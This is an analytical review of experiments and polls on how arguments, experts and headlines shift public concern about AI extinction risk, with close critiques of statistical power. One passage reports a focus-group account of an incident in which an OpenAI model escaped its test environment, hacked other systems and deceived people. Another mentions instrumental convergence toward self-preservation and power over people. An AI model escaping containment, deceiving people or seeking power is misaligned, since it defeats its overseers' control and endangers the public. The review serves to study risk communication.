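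The story did best on both measures. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) similarly describes a "sizable persuasive effect" after its researchers replaced company leaders' warnings with an account of a real incident, though they tested the two versions weeks apart.

### How much of the ranking could be chance

If Grace and Young divided the 500 people in the main round evenly, about 45 read each text. At the overall rates, 9 of them would raise their estimate and 7 would lower it. A few people changing their minds could move a text several places in the ranking.

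Suppose that all eleven texts had the same effect, so that 20% of readers went up and 15% went down, a net rise of 5 percentage points. In a group of 45, the margin of error on that net figure would be about 17 points either way. By chance alone, the highest of the eleven results would typically be about +19 and the lowest about −9, and the expert text would have a 1 in 11 chance of coming last.

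Even the overall result is uncertain. About 100 people went up and 75 went down. If the two directions were equally likely, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

The answer formats added more noise. Estimates made with the slider moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice without remembering the number. People who used buttons gave much lower estimates from the start. Young thinks this was because the buttons included "<1%" and "1–5%", which made low answers seem more acceptable. If so, the experts' 5% should have lowered button users' estimates less than those of people who typed a number or used the slider. But splitting 45 people among three formats leaves about 15 in each, far too few to check this.

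The buttons also distort the size of a change. Grace and Young converted each range to a single number, roughly its geometric mean, which is about 11% for the 5–25% button and about 2% for the 1–5% button. Someone whose estimate fell from 24% to 8% would press the same button twice and register no change, while a fall from 6% to 4% would register as about 9 points.

### A text about music

Grace and Young introduced the placebo, like the real arguments, as an argument that advanced AI "might threaten humanity", but then argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

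The placebo ranked third from last at raising P(doom), ahead of only expert opinion and one other text. But people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts. The differences in ratings were small, since every text averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and Grace and Young concluded that the placebo looked much like the others. They called this a blow to the idea that arguments are more compelling than random noise and that the public can tell the difference.

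The text could be a good argument that AI will change music, and participants who answered "How compelling did you find this argument?" may have been rating that, without thinking that AI music threatens humanity. This would make the ratings less damning. The question should have specified which claim the argument was meant to support.

Changes in P(doom) avoid this ambiguity, but they were often just as hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their P(doom) from 26% to 0%, commenting that most people expect the technology to turn out well. Grace and Young found that ratings, changes in probability and written comments were often inconsistent with each other. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of what changed anyone's mind, and a campaign that chose its messages by asking people what they found compelling might pick ineffective ones.

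### What happened when people also read objections

The first round surprised Grace and Young because people mostly became less worried, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young later attributed this to a list of counterarguments under each text. Where the list was included, 21 people lowered their P(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When they removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, estimates rose overall.

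A split of 21 to 7 would be unlikely if people were just as prone to go up as down. But there were only 40 people, and the rounds being compared may have differed in other ways. Still, objections could easily have this effect, because they gave participants who had never considered why AI might be harmless two or three reasons, with no reply from the other side. One reader suggested adding a response to each objection to see whether the effect came from the objections themselves or merely from their existence.

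Outside experiments, people usually hear warnings about AI alongside objections. The main round left out the objections, so the small average rise it found is probably larger than the same arguments would produce in an ordinary news story or debate.

The expert text included the objection that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

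### Why readers who knew the subject disliked the expert argument

AI Impacts also polled its blog readers on each of the ten arguments. It ran similar polls on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have discussed AI risk for many years, asking whether people found each argument compelling. One reader there was surprised that AI Impacts' voters had made expert opinion the least compelling of the ten, and asked others to explain, because the argument "looks obviously good to me".

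Some replied that AI experts have a poor record on this subject, because most of them dismissed the idea of human-level AI for years and their forecasts change with the wording of a question. One reader argued that five years earlier, someone could have claimed that nearly all experts rejected the risk. The reader who had asked the original question answered that the experts could have disagreed about whether AI is quite risky, so their agreement is important evidence, especially when it comes from people outside one's own circle.

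Others thought the experts had the wrong skills. Most AI researchers know how to build machine learning systems, which doesn't make them good at predicting discoveries that may never happen or the effects of AI on civilisation.

A different complaint was that expert opinion isn't what makes AI dangerous, and that the experts must have had other reasons for becoming worried, which someone who knows them can assess directly. The same reader said expert opinion doesn't help anyone look for solutions. An alignment researcher can't use it to decide which mathematics to work on, and it may lead a politician to look for a compromise between the experts and other voters instead of a policy that would work. Another reader said the argument was only for people who don't know much about the subject.

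A reader objected on the blog that the polls didn't distinguish between thinking an existential risk is possible and thinking it is likely. An expert estimate of 5% supports the first view but hardly the second. The reader wrote that the difference matters because a small but credible threat and a near certainty call for very different responses.

The LessWrong voters chose to take part, and most of them probably knew the other nine arguments already, so their votes are weak evidence about the general public. Most of their complaints are about whether expert opinion is a good reason to believe in the risk, which is a separate question from whether it persuades people. Expert opinion came last in both places, but in the public poll it failed to raise the number respondents gave, while on LessWrong people judged it as reasoning.

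### How to repair the poll

The most important change in a new experiment would be to vary the number people read. The survey behind the 5% median had a mean of 16%, so the experiment could randomly assign people to read either figure, or to read only that many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously. If estimates rose in the group that read 16% and fell in the group that read 5%, the public would be following the figure, which could easily have looked like indifference to experts in the original poll.

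But people also tend to move their estimates toward any number they have just seen, whoever it comes from. To separate this effect from trust in experts, another group could be told that the same 5% was the median answer from ordinary members of the public. Only the extra movement among people who were told it came from experts would be evidence of deference.

The analysis should then measure both whether people's estimates rose and how far they moved toward the experts' figure, given where they started. It should also include questions that don't involve probabilities, such as how worried people are and whether governments should act. Someone whose P(doom) falls from 24% to 10% while they become more supportive of regulation has responded to the experts in a way that P(doom) alone wouldn't show.

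All participants should answer in the same format, and the question about compellingness should ask how strong a reason the text gives for thinking that AI threatens humanity. Some groups should read the expert text together with another argument. The counterarguments could also be included again, as long as participants within a single round are randomly assigned to see them or not.

Finally, the experiment would need many more people. It would take about 550 people per text to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two texts in the net share of people who raise their estimates. For the original eleven texts, that is about 6,000 people, 12 times as many as in the main round.

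## Does mentioning worried experts change answers to a poll?

On 3 April, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support the six-month pause in AI development that the Future of Life Institute's open letter had called for in March. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 69% to 13%. But YouGov began the question by telling people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Some people may have backed the pause only because they had just heard who wanted it.

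### Three ways of asking about a pause

A few days later, YouGov tested this in a poll of 1,000 American citizens, randomly assigning each person to one of three versions of the question. When the question had no introduction, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. With the original introduction about the technology leaders, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. The longest version added a reply from critics, who thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring enormous benefits. With that version, 60% supported a pause and 20% opposed it.

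The introduction is mostly an endorsement cue. It gives the number of signatories and their line of work but no names, and "profound risks" doesn't explain how AI would do harm. But it also describes the pause more fully than the bare question does, as a worldwide pause on certain large-scale systems. Someone who worries about falling behind China might prefer a worldwide pause whoever called for it, so the technology leaders' endorsement may not account for all 4 extra points.

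Everyone in the poll had also just answered questions about human extinction, including how concerned they were about nine possible causes, one of them AI. Such questions can themselves raise concern. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction, yet 66% were concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons, which is only one way it could happen. After considering whether AI might end humanity, people may have been less affected by a warning from technology leaders, or more willing to believe one.

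### How large the effect could have been

YouGov concluded that the wording "seems to have little effect here". That is a fair description of a 4-point difference, but the poll was too small to show that the effect really was little. With about 333 people per arm, the margin of error on the difference between 57% and 61% is:

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 333) ≈ 0.075

The margin of error is 7.5 percentage points either way, so the 95% interval for the effect of the introduction runs from roughly −3 to +11. YouGov weighted the responses to match the population, which probably makes the true interval a little wider. An 11-point rise would be a large effect for one sentence, while a 3-point fall would mean that mentioning the technology leaders dissuaded a few people.

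The other comparisons are just as imprecise. Opposition fell by 3 points when people read about the leaders, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Adding the critics lowered support by 1 point, with an interval from about −8 to +6, so the poll can't show whether the critics cancelled any effect the leaders had.

If the introduction really raises support by 4 points, an experiment of this size had less than a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Reaching the 80% chance that researchers usually aim for would take about 2,370 people per version. If YouGov had divided the 20,810 people in its first poll, a week earlier, among the three versions, the margin of error would have been about 1.6 points, and the poll would very likely have detected a 4-point effect.

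### Why comparisons between surveys are weaker

The original wording, which mentioned the leaders, got 69% support on 3 April and 61% when YouGov repeated it between 7 and 11 April. That 8-point drop is twice the 4-point difference between the version with the leaders and the bare question, which got 57% in the later poll. The letter was more recent news during the first poll, which also included adults who weren't citizens and asked beforehand whether AI would overtake human intelligence. Comparing the first poll's 69% with the later 57% would suggest that mentioning the leaders added 12 points, three times the estimate from random assignment.

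The same problem affects a softer version of the question from 14 April. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, surveyed 2,444 Americans for Rethink Priorities, a think tank. To avoid hinting at the answer they expected, they wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and that others disagreed. They estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it.

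| Survey in April 2023 | What people read before the question | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Over 1,000 leaders and their fears | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing about the letter | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Over 1,000 leaders and their fears | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same, with critics' reply | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
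| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | "Some" leaders, with others disagreeing | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording may explain the lower support. People might take a warning less seriously when it comes from "some" leaders and other leaders disagree. But Elsey and Moss also offered a neutral answer, which 20% of people chose, while YouGov's respondents could only take a side or say they weren't sure. The last column of the table excludes people who took no side, and an 8-point gap remains between the two versions that included an opposing view. This gap could still come from the different samples, since Elsey and Moss recruited paid participants through Prolific and used a statistical model to adjust the answers to the American population.

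Comparing surveys is more useful for checking whether a result holds under many conditions. Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version, including the one that didn't mention the letter. Mentioning the leaders' endorsement therefore can't be the only reason a majority of Americans polled supported a pause, though many could have heard about the letter in the news.

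Answers can also shift a great deal when the question doesn't mention experts. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies on local data centres. A ban got 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% when the alternative included safety and security requirements. This 19-point drop is reasonable, because voters had been offered a better alternative. If a pollster adds experts to a question and changes the alternative at the same time, they may credit the experts with an effect that came mostly from the new alternative.

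### What frightening headlines did

The YouGov test measured support for a policy. The best evidence on how a short warning affects what people believe about AI comes from much larger experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present problems such as bias and misinformation.

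The researchers ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, including 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw no headlines.

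The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P-values because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. By the usual standard, a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

| Experiment and scale | Effect on catastrophic risks | Adjusted P | Effect on present harms | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
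| February, 1 to 5 | 0.28 | below 0.01 | 0.18 | below 0.01 |
| June, 1 to 5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| June, 1 to 10 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The effect on catastrophic risks was 6% or 7% of the scale's range on the five-point scale and about 3% on the ten-point scale, where the 95% interval before adjustment runs from almost nothing to about 0.6 points. So five alarming headlines probably make people think AI is slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't reliably make people less concerned about present harms, which people still thought more likely than catastrophe.

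Ratings of present harms also rose in every row, by about half as much as ratings of catastrophic risks or a little more. Only the February increase is statistically convincing, but the pattern suggests that some readers may simply have come to think AI is more powerful, without being persuaded of anything specific about extinction.

The capability question is also hard to interpret. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. A person can believe that AI could end humanity but almost certainly won't, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean a higher P(doom). Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. Their main article charts the answers about the likelihood of catastrophe but doesn't estimate the headlines' effect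 on them.

A more basic limitation is that the experiments don't isolate experts' influence, because Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines by subject and didn't compare ones that cite experts with ones that only describe a danger. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Real headlines about extinction often report that somebody has warned of it. For example, the title of Roose's article on the 2023 statement included "Industry Leaders Warn". If any of the rewritten headlines kept such a phrase, the measured effect includes any influence of that endorsement. Each person in the catastrophe group saw five headlines before answering, so the group's average can't show how much any single one contributed.

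### The experiment that is still missing

By late 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment on extinction risk that gives people the same warning with and without its source.

The nearest recent work is about AI's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with *consensus messages*, which state what share of experts agree on something. The messages made people think that more scientists agreed. People who perceived more agreement had more hope and more favourable beliefs about AI, which in turn were linked to more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it.

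This is some evidence that expert agreement can influence opinions about AI, but the researchers describe the effect on support as indirect. People were assigned messages at random, so the study shows that the messages changed what they thought scientists believed. It doesn't show that this change produced the hope or the support, because people who think scientists agree may differ in other ways from people who don't. Believing a warning about extinction also means accepting something unpleasant, and hope is unlikely to help people do that.

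Mentioning worried experts might have a weak effect because people who distrust AI scientists may ignore their warnings. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, and that this didn't improve between 2024 and 2025. Their strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. People who already think AI scientists are reckless might still be impressed to hear them admit the danger.

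The reaction also seems to depend on the audience. In focus groups that Engagious ran in the summer of 2026, liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. The groups were small and had no control arm, so this is only a reason to look for the same split in a proper experiment. If the split exists, the 4-point effect in YouGov's poll could be an average of a larger effect on some Americans and none on others.

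### Why support for a pause could rise without more fear

An endorsement could make people more willing to support a policy without changing how dangerous they think AI is. For example, a woman who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% might worry about it but oppose a pause because she assumes it would wreck the technology industry. If she then learns that more than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause, she may decide the industry could survive one and support it, while still putting the risk at 5%.

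She might also have favoured a pause all along but thought it sounded eccentric. Knowing that prominent people have asked for one makes the opinion easier to admit, even to a pollster. In both cases she learns something about the pause from the letter, and she doesn't need to learn anything new about the risk.

Many people support restrictions on AI without expecting it to cause extinction. Elsey and Moss estimated that only 22% of American adults thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely, less than half the share who supported a pause. By June 2023, 59% agreed with the 2023 statement, according to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. In the first round of Engagious' focus groups, people supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. However, Elsey and Moss found that people who thought extinction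 more likely were also more likely to support a pause.

YouGov's two polls provide a rough check on whether the letter changed concern about extinction. In the first, people read about the technology leaders and their fears before saying how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. In the second, YouGov asked about concern before mentioning the letter, and the result was again 46%. This is consistent with the letter having little effect on fear of extinction, but YouGov had also changed several other things between the polls, which could have hidden an effect.

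The randomised part of the second poll also can't show whether mentioning experts changes answers about extinction, because people answered those questions before they reached the three versions of the pause question. To find out, a pollster would have to show people the endorsement first, then ask about both the risk and the policy.

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment that measured several outcomes. Information about AI's risks led people to believe that unrestricted use of AI tools would weaken children's quantitative skills in the long run. The information also increased support for collective restrictions, but had almost no effect on people's own demand for the tools. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible AI development. Their main article doesn't give the results, but the data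 are public, so other researchers could check whether the headlines that changed beliefs about catastrophe also changed support for action.

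## How far does hearing the reasoning move people?

A headline is too short to explain a four-step argument. A few studies have given people more than that: a passage to read, a news video, or an hour with a well-known advocate of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone. Members of the public usually became somewhat more worried on average, while AI experts hardly changed their minds.

### An evening at Harvard

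On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, its co-author and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, summarised the book's case in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience for another 13. One of the objections Kestin had collected beforehand was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

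In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report how the audience answered the same online questions before and after the event. They received 129 answers before it and 113 after, and could match 89 people across the two surveys.

People gave their P(doom) by choosing one of seven ranges, on the assumption that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The mean rose by 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, so 20 points was the smallest rise the median could show.

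| How much people said they already knew about the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The groups were small, with 15 newcomers and 10 experts. Nine newcomers (60%) moved up, but with so few people, the true share among similar newcomers could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. No experts moved up, and two moved down. Still, if newcomers and experts had been equally likely to move up, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

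Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate objections such as the one about language models, but this is a guess about two people. Everyone in the table also described their earlier knowledge only after the event. Those who had just changed their minds might have concluded that they had known little beforehand, and those who hadn't might have concluded that they had already heard the arguments. This could produce some of the pattern even if earlier knowledge made no difference.

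Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as evidence that people really updated their beliefs. But listening to a confident speaker could make people more confident whether or not they followed his reasoning.

### What the Harvard survey couldn't separate

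Random changes between the two surveys would have lowered about as many estimates as they raised, so something about the evening raised people's estimates. There was no control group, such as a similar audience at a talk about AI in medicine, so it's hard to tell what it was. Some of the 89 may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the results exaggerate his effect.

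The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the sentence in the 2023 statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to attend a lecture with that title may be more open to the argument than others who know as little about it.

The main difficulty for the question of trust is that Soares's audience could have been moved by his standing as well as his arguments. He runs a research institute, he had written a book on the subject, and Harvard co-hosted the event. The pattern in the table fits either explanation. A new argument should have most effect on people who haven't heard it, but people who know little about a subject also have the most reason to trust someone who has studied it for years. To separate the two effects, a second audience would have to hear the same case from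 an unknown speaker.

The Harvard evening suggests that people can hear objections and still become more worried. In the first round of Grace and Young's polls, by contrast, people read a warning with a list of objections, and most of those who changed their estimates lowered them. Soares could answer the objections at Harvard, which may explain the difference, but the two audiences also had little in common.

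### Why AI experts hardly moved

If the arguments persuade newcomers, they might also persuade AI researchers who have never come across them. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, included a small test of this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety.

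They first rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." The survey software then randomly gave each person one of four texts to read:

- Stuart Russell's summary of the fear that AI systems won't share human goals
- an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies
- a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
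- an ordinary *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, as a baseline

After reading, participants rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts produced similar answers. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible. Field thinks the lack of change shows that experts hold firm and coherent worldviews, and that they may be defensive about them.

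The test was too small to support that. Only 87 people reached the second set of ratings, or about 22 per text. If people's first and second ratings correlated at 0.8, the survey could reliably detect a difference between two texts only if it was at least about 0.6 points. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, five alarming headlines moved members of the public by less than half that much on a five-point scale. The survey would have had about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect that size.

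Some of the experts did engage with the reasoning. One complained that the passage they read extrapolated "naively" from a graph, and said that anyone who could predict the future from trends would be rich. This expert considered the argument and rejected it, but an average change in concern doesn't distinguish such a reader from one who skimmed the text.

Field also asked the experts how well they knew basic concepts in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. It is one reason to expect the third step of the argument about competent AI systems with the wrong goals, in which they gain power over people. Only 21% of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who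 had heard of it.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests, or had only heard the name.

These numbers show that many machine learning experts haven't studied the case for extinction risk, but the numbers also partly measure knowledge of vocabulary. About half of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence means, so at least some of them must have accepted the idea without knowing its name. Many experts were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from machine learning itself. For example, 43% didn't know empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory.

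The experts who knew instrumental convergence were a little less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and the sample included safety researchers, who were both worried and familiar with the research. At Harvard, people who knew more about the arguments didn't start with significantly higher or lower estimates.

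### Was extinction a weak argument or a weak topic?

Some campaigners have concluded that the public will never respond to arguments about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

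In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, but still ranked fourth.

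This method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them changed a belief. Someone who became more worried after reading each of the 18 messages would still have to name one in each set of four as the least compelling. A mother might raise her estimate of the risk of extinction after reading about it and still choose the message about children, because that message would get her to call her representative.

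The messages were also too short to explain how AI could cause extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues kept them to a similar length and varied the tactic, using stories, appeals to consensus and plain descriptions of a risk. They found that the theme mattered more than the tactic. This is good evidence that extinction is an unpopular topic for a short campaign message, at least compared with jobs and children, but it is little evidence about how people respond when they hear the reasoning at length.

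With only three messages per theme, a single sentence can also change the ranking. The mental health theme would have averaged zero, but one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real scored badly enough to lower the average below zero. The extinction theme might likewise have scored higher with three different sentences.

Trippenbach and colleagues go further and write that the rationality of the argument "simply fails" against most people's lived experience. They offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI risk.

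People may find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction without becoming more worried about either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people stayed largely unworried about their jobs even when researchers told them that AI could soon take those jobs.

### Why "79% more concerned" is weak evidence

The most impressive result in this literature comes from one of the weakest measures, participants' own reports of whether a text changed their concern. In Wilson's pilot study, 79% of the 100 participants said that a short text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI (27% slightly, 31% moderately and 21% much more). They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, including answering the questions and entering their payment details. Wilson concluded that influencing concern about AI is "highly tractable".

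Studies that measure people's views before and after they hear the reasoning give smaller numbers. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, surveyed 500 people for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks. Each of ten groups of 50 read one news article or watched one video. Before and after, participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, and 40% ranked AI higher or added it to their list the second time. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

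| Study | What people read or heard | How researchers measured the change | Share more worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | One text, about 3 minutes | People said whether they had changed | 79% |
| Georgiadis | One news article or video | AI's place in a list of extinction causes, before and after | 40% |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion, about an hour | P(doom) range, before and after | 33% |
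| Grace and Young | One short text | P(doom), before and after | 20% |

If Wilson's participants were right about how much they changed, three minutes of reading moved more than twice the share of people that an hour with Soares did. The wide ranges in the Harvard survey would have hidden small changes, but Wilson's 52% includes only people who reported at least a moderate change. The comparison is rough because the audiences and outcomes differed. Wilson asked people to judge their own change, which probably explains much of the gap, because people asked this way often just report how worried they are.

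Wilson also misreads the Cohen's *f* of 0.228 he reports as showing that the texts had a moderate effect on concern. Cohen's *f* measures how much the averages for the four texts differ from each other, compared with the spread of individual answers, so it would be zero if every text had raised concern equally.

Asking before and after is better, but without a control group, part of the rise may come from people giving the answer they think the researcher wants. The average rise in Georgiadis's surveys was 6.8 points, about the same as at Harvard, although her participants saw only one news item. The longer case presented at Harvard apparently didn't produce a larger change, though the audience there began with much higher estimates.

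Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, which could mean that seeing and hearing people matters more than what they say. One CNN clip, which featured the physicist Stephen Hawking and the writer James Barrat, seemed especially effective. Two readers of the study's summary attributed this to the speakers rather than the argument. One suspected that Hawking's reputation was responsible, and the other thought Barrat was simply an excellent speaker.

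In similar surveys, *AI x-risk in the news* found that average concern rose by 1.5 points after items from *The Economist* and CNN, and by 0.7 points after a Fox News video. It suggests that reputable outlets are more persuasive. But the items also differed in content, so the ones that raised concern more may just have explained the danger better.

### How long does the change last?

None of these studies reports what its participants thought a week or a month later. Field lists this among his survey's limitations, and Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. Results on other topics are mixed. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) found that some changes in attitudes to a legal market in kidneys remained 18 weeks after a conversation with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*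 (2026), a much longer campaign hardly changed opinions on a universal basic income.

A follow-up would need many more people than a survey that ends the same day. Suppose an argument raises concern by 6 points out of 100, and half of the increase disappears within seven weeks. Under the same assumptions as for the four-arm experiment, detecting the remaining 3 points takes about 1,090 people per arm, compared with 270 for the full 6 points. If 29% of people dropped out, as Sheen saw over seven weeks, researchers would have to start with about 1,530 per arm.

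Even a lasting change wouldn't prove that the reasoning caused it, because people who trust Soares may go on trusting him. And a change that fades could still have come from the reasoning, since people forget good arguments too. Researchers could get better evidence by asking participants, weeks later, to explain in their own words how AI could cause extinction. In Sheen's experiments, attitudes had changed more among people who remembered the conversation vividly, but not among those who remembered the argument accurately.

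### Reasoning, vividness and attention

A real event can both frighten and inform people. In August 2026, Engagious told focus groups about what became known as the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Some compared it with *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The story is vivid enough to scare people who learn nothing from it. But it also supports the argument about AI risk by showing that an AI system can act against its developers' wishes, which gives a careful listener good reason to worry more.

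An experiment could separate these influences by randomly assigning people to read texts of the same length with different content. The table shows how their concern about extinction should differ from that of a group that reads nothing if only one of the three influences matters.

| Text | If only reasoning matters | If only vividness matters | If only attention to AI matters |
|---|---|---|---|
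| A dry explanation of the four steps | Rises | Little change | Rises |
| A vivid story in which AI attacks people for no stated reason | Little change | Rises | Rises |
| A neutral account of how companies train AI systems | Little change | Little change | Rises |

All three probably matter, so the researcher would be looking for differences of only a few points. Testing whether readers understood the explanation would help interpret the results. But comparing those who understood it with those who didn't isn't enough, because the first group may have been more interested in AI from the start.

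A stronger check is to remove one of the argument's four steps. After people read their text and give a P(doom), the researcher could ask what their estimate would be if engineers found a reliable way to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. People who became worried because they followed the argument should lower their estimates the most. The researcher would have to ask the control group the same question, because such a discovery would also reassure many people who had never heard the argument.

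## What happens when message and messenger both vary?

The Harvard study couldn't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of his standing. A few researchers have avoided this problem by varying a text about AI and its source independently. None of their experiments is about extinction, but they test whether people find a message about AI more convincing when an expert delivers it.

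### The same text from scientists or from the news

The most informative of these experiments is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a preregistered survey of 2,142 Americans. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one paragraph, either positive or negative, about how AI affects the environment. The positive paragraph included an estimate that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. The negative one included a warning that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland does.

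Each paragraph came in two versions, one citing scientists and the other citing a news article, with the rest of the wording almost identical. Participants then rated how they thought AI would affect the environment, from −100 (negatively) to 100 (positively). The control group averaged 8.5, and the table shows how far each version shifted ratings from that average.

| | Scientists as source | News as source |
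|---|---|---|
| **Positive text** | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| **Negative text** | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The gap in beliefs between the positive and negative texts was 49 points for the scientists' versions and 51 for the news versions. If people found scientists more persuasive, the scientists' gap should have been wider, because their positive text would have raised beliefs more and their negative text would have lowered them more. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 10 points on the difference between the gaps, so the scientists' gap could be anywhere from 12 points narrower to 8 points wider. Even if it were 8 points wider, citing scientists would have made the texts only about 15% more persuasive.

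Participants already trusted scientists more than the news media. Before reading anything, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and its trust in the news media at 47. Probably few people overlooked the source, because the survey asked them to name it right after they read the text, though Brodeur and colleagues don't report how many answered correctly.

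The source made little difference to the other 13 outcomes either, which ranged from support for subsidies to plans to use chatbots. The one exception was that the positive text made people keener on AI-enabled fridges when it cited scientists. With 14 outcomes and two texts, chance alone would typically produce one or two such exceptions. (A sentence in the paper's discussion says that the messenger generally did matter, but the results show that a "not" is missing.)

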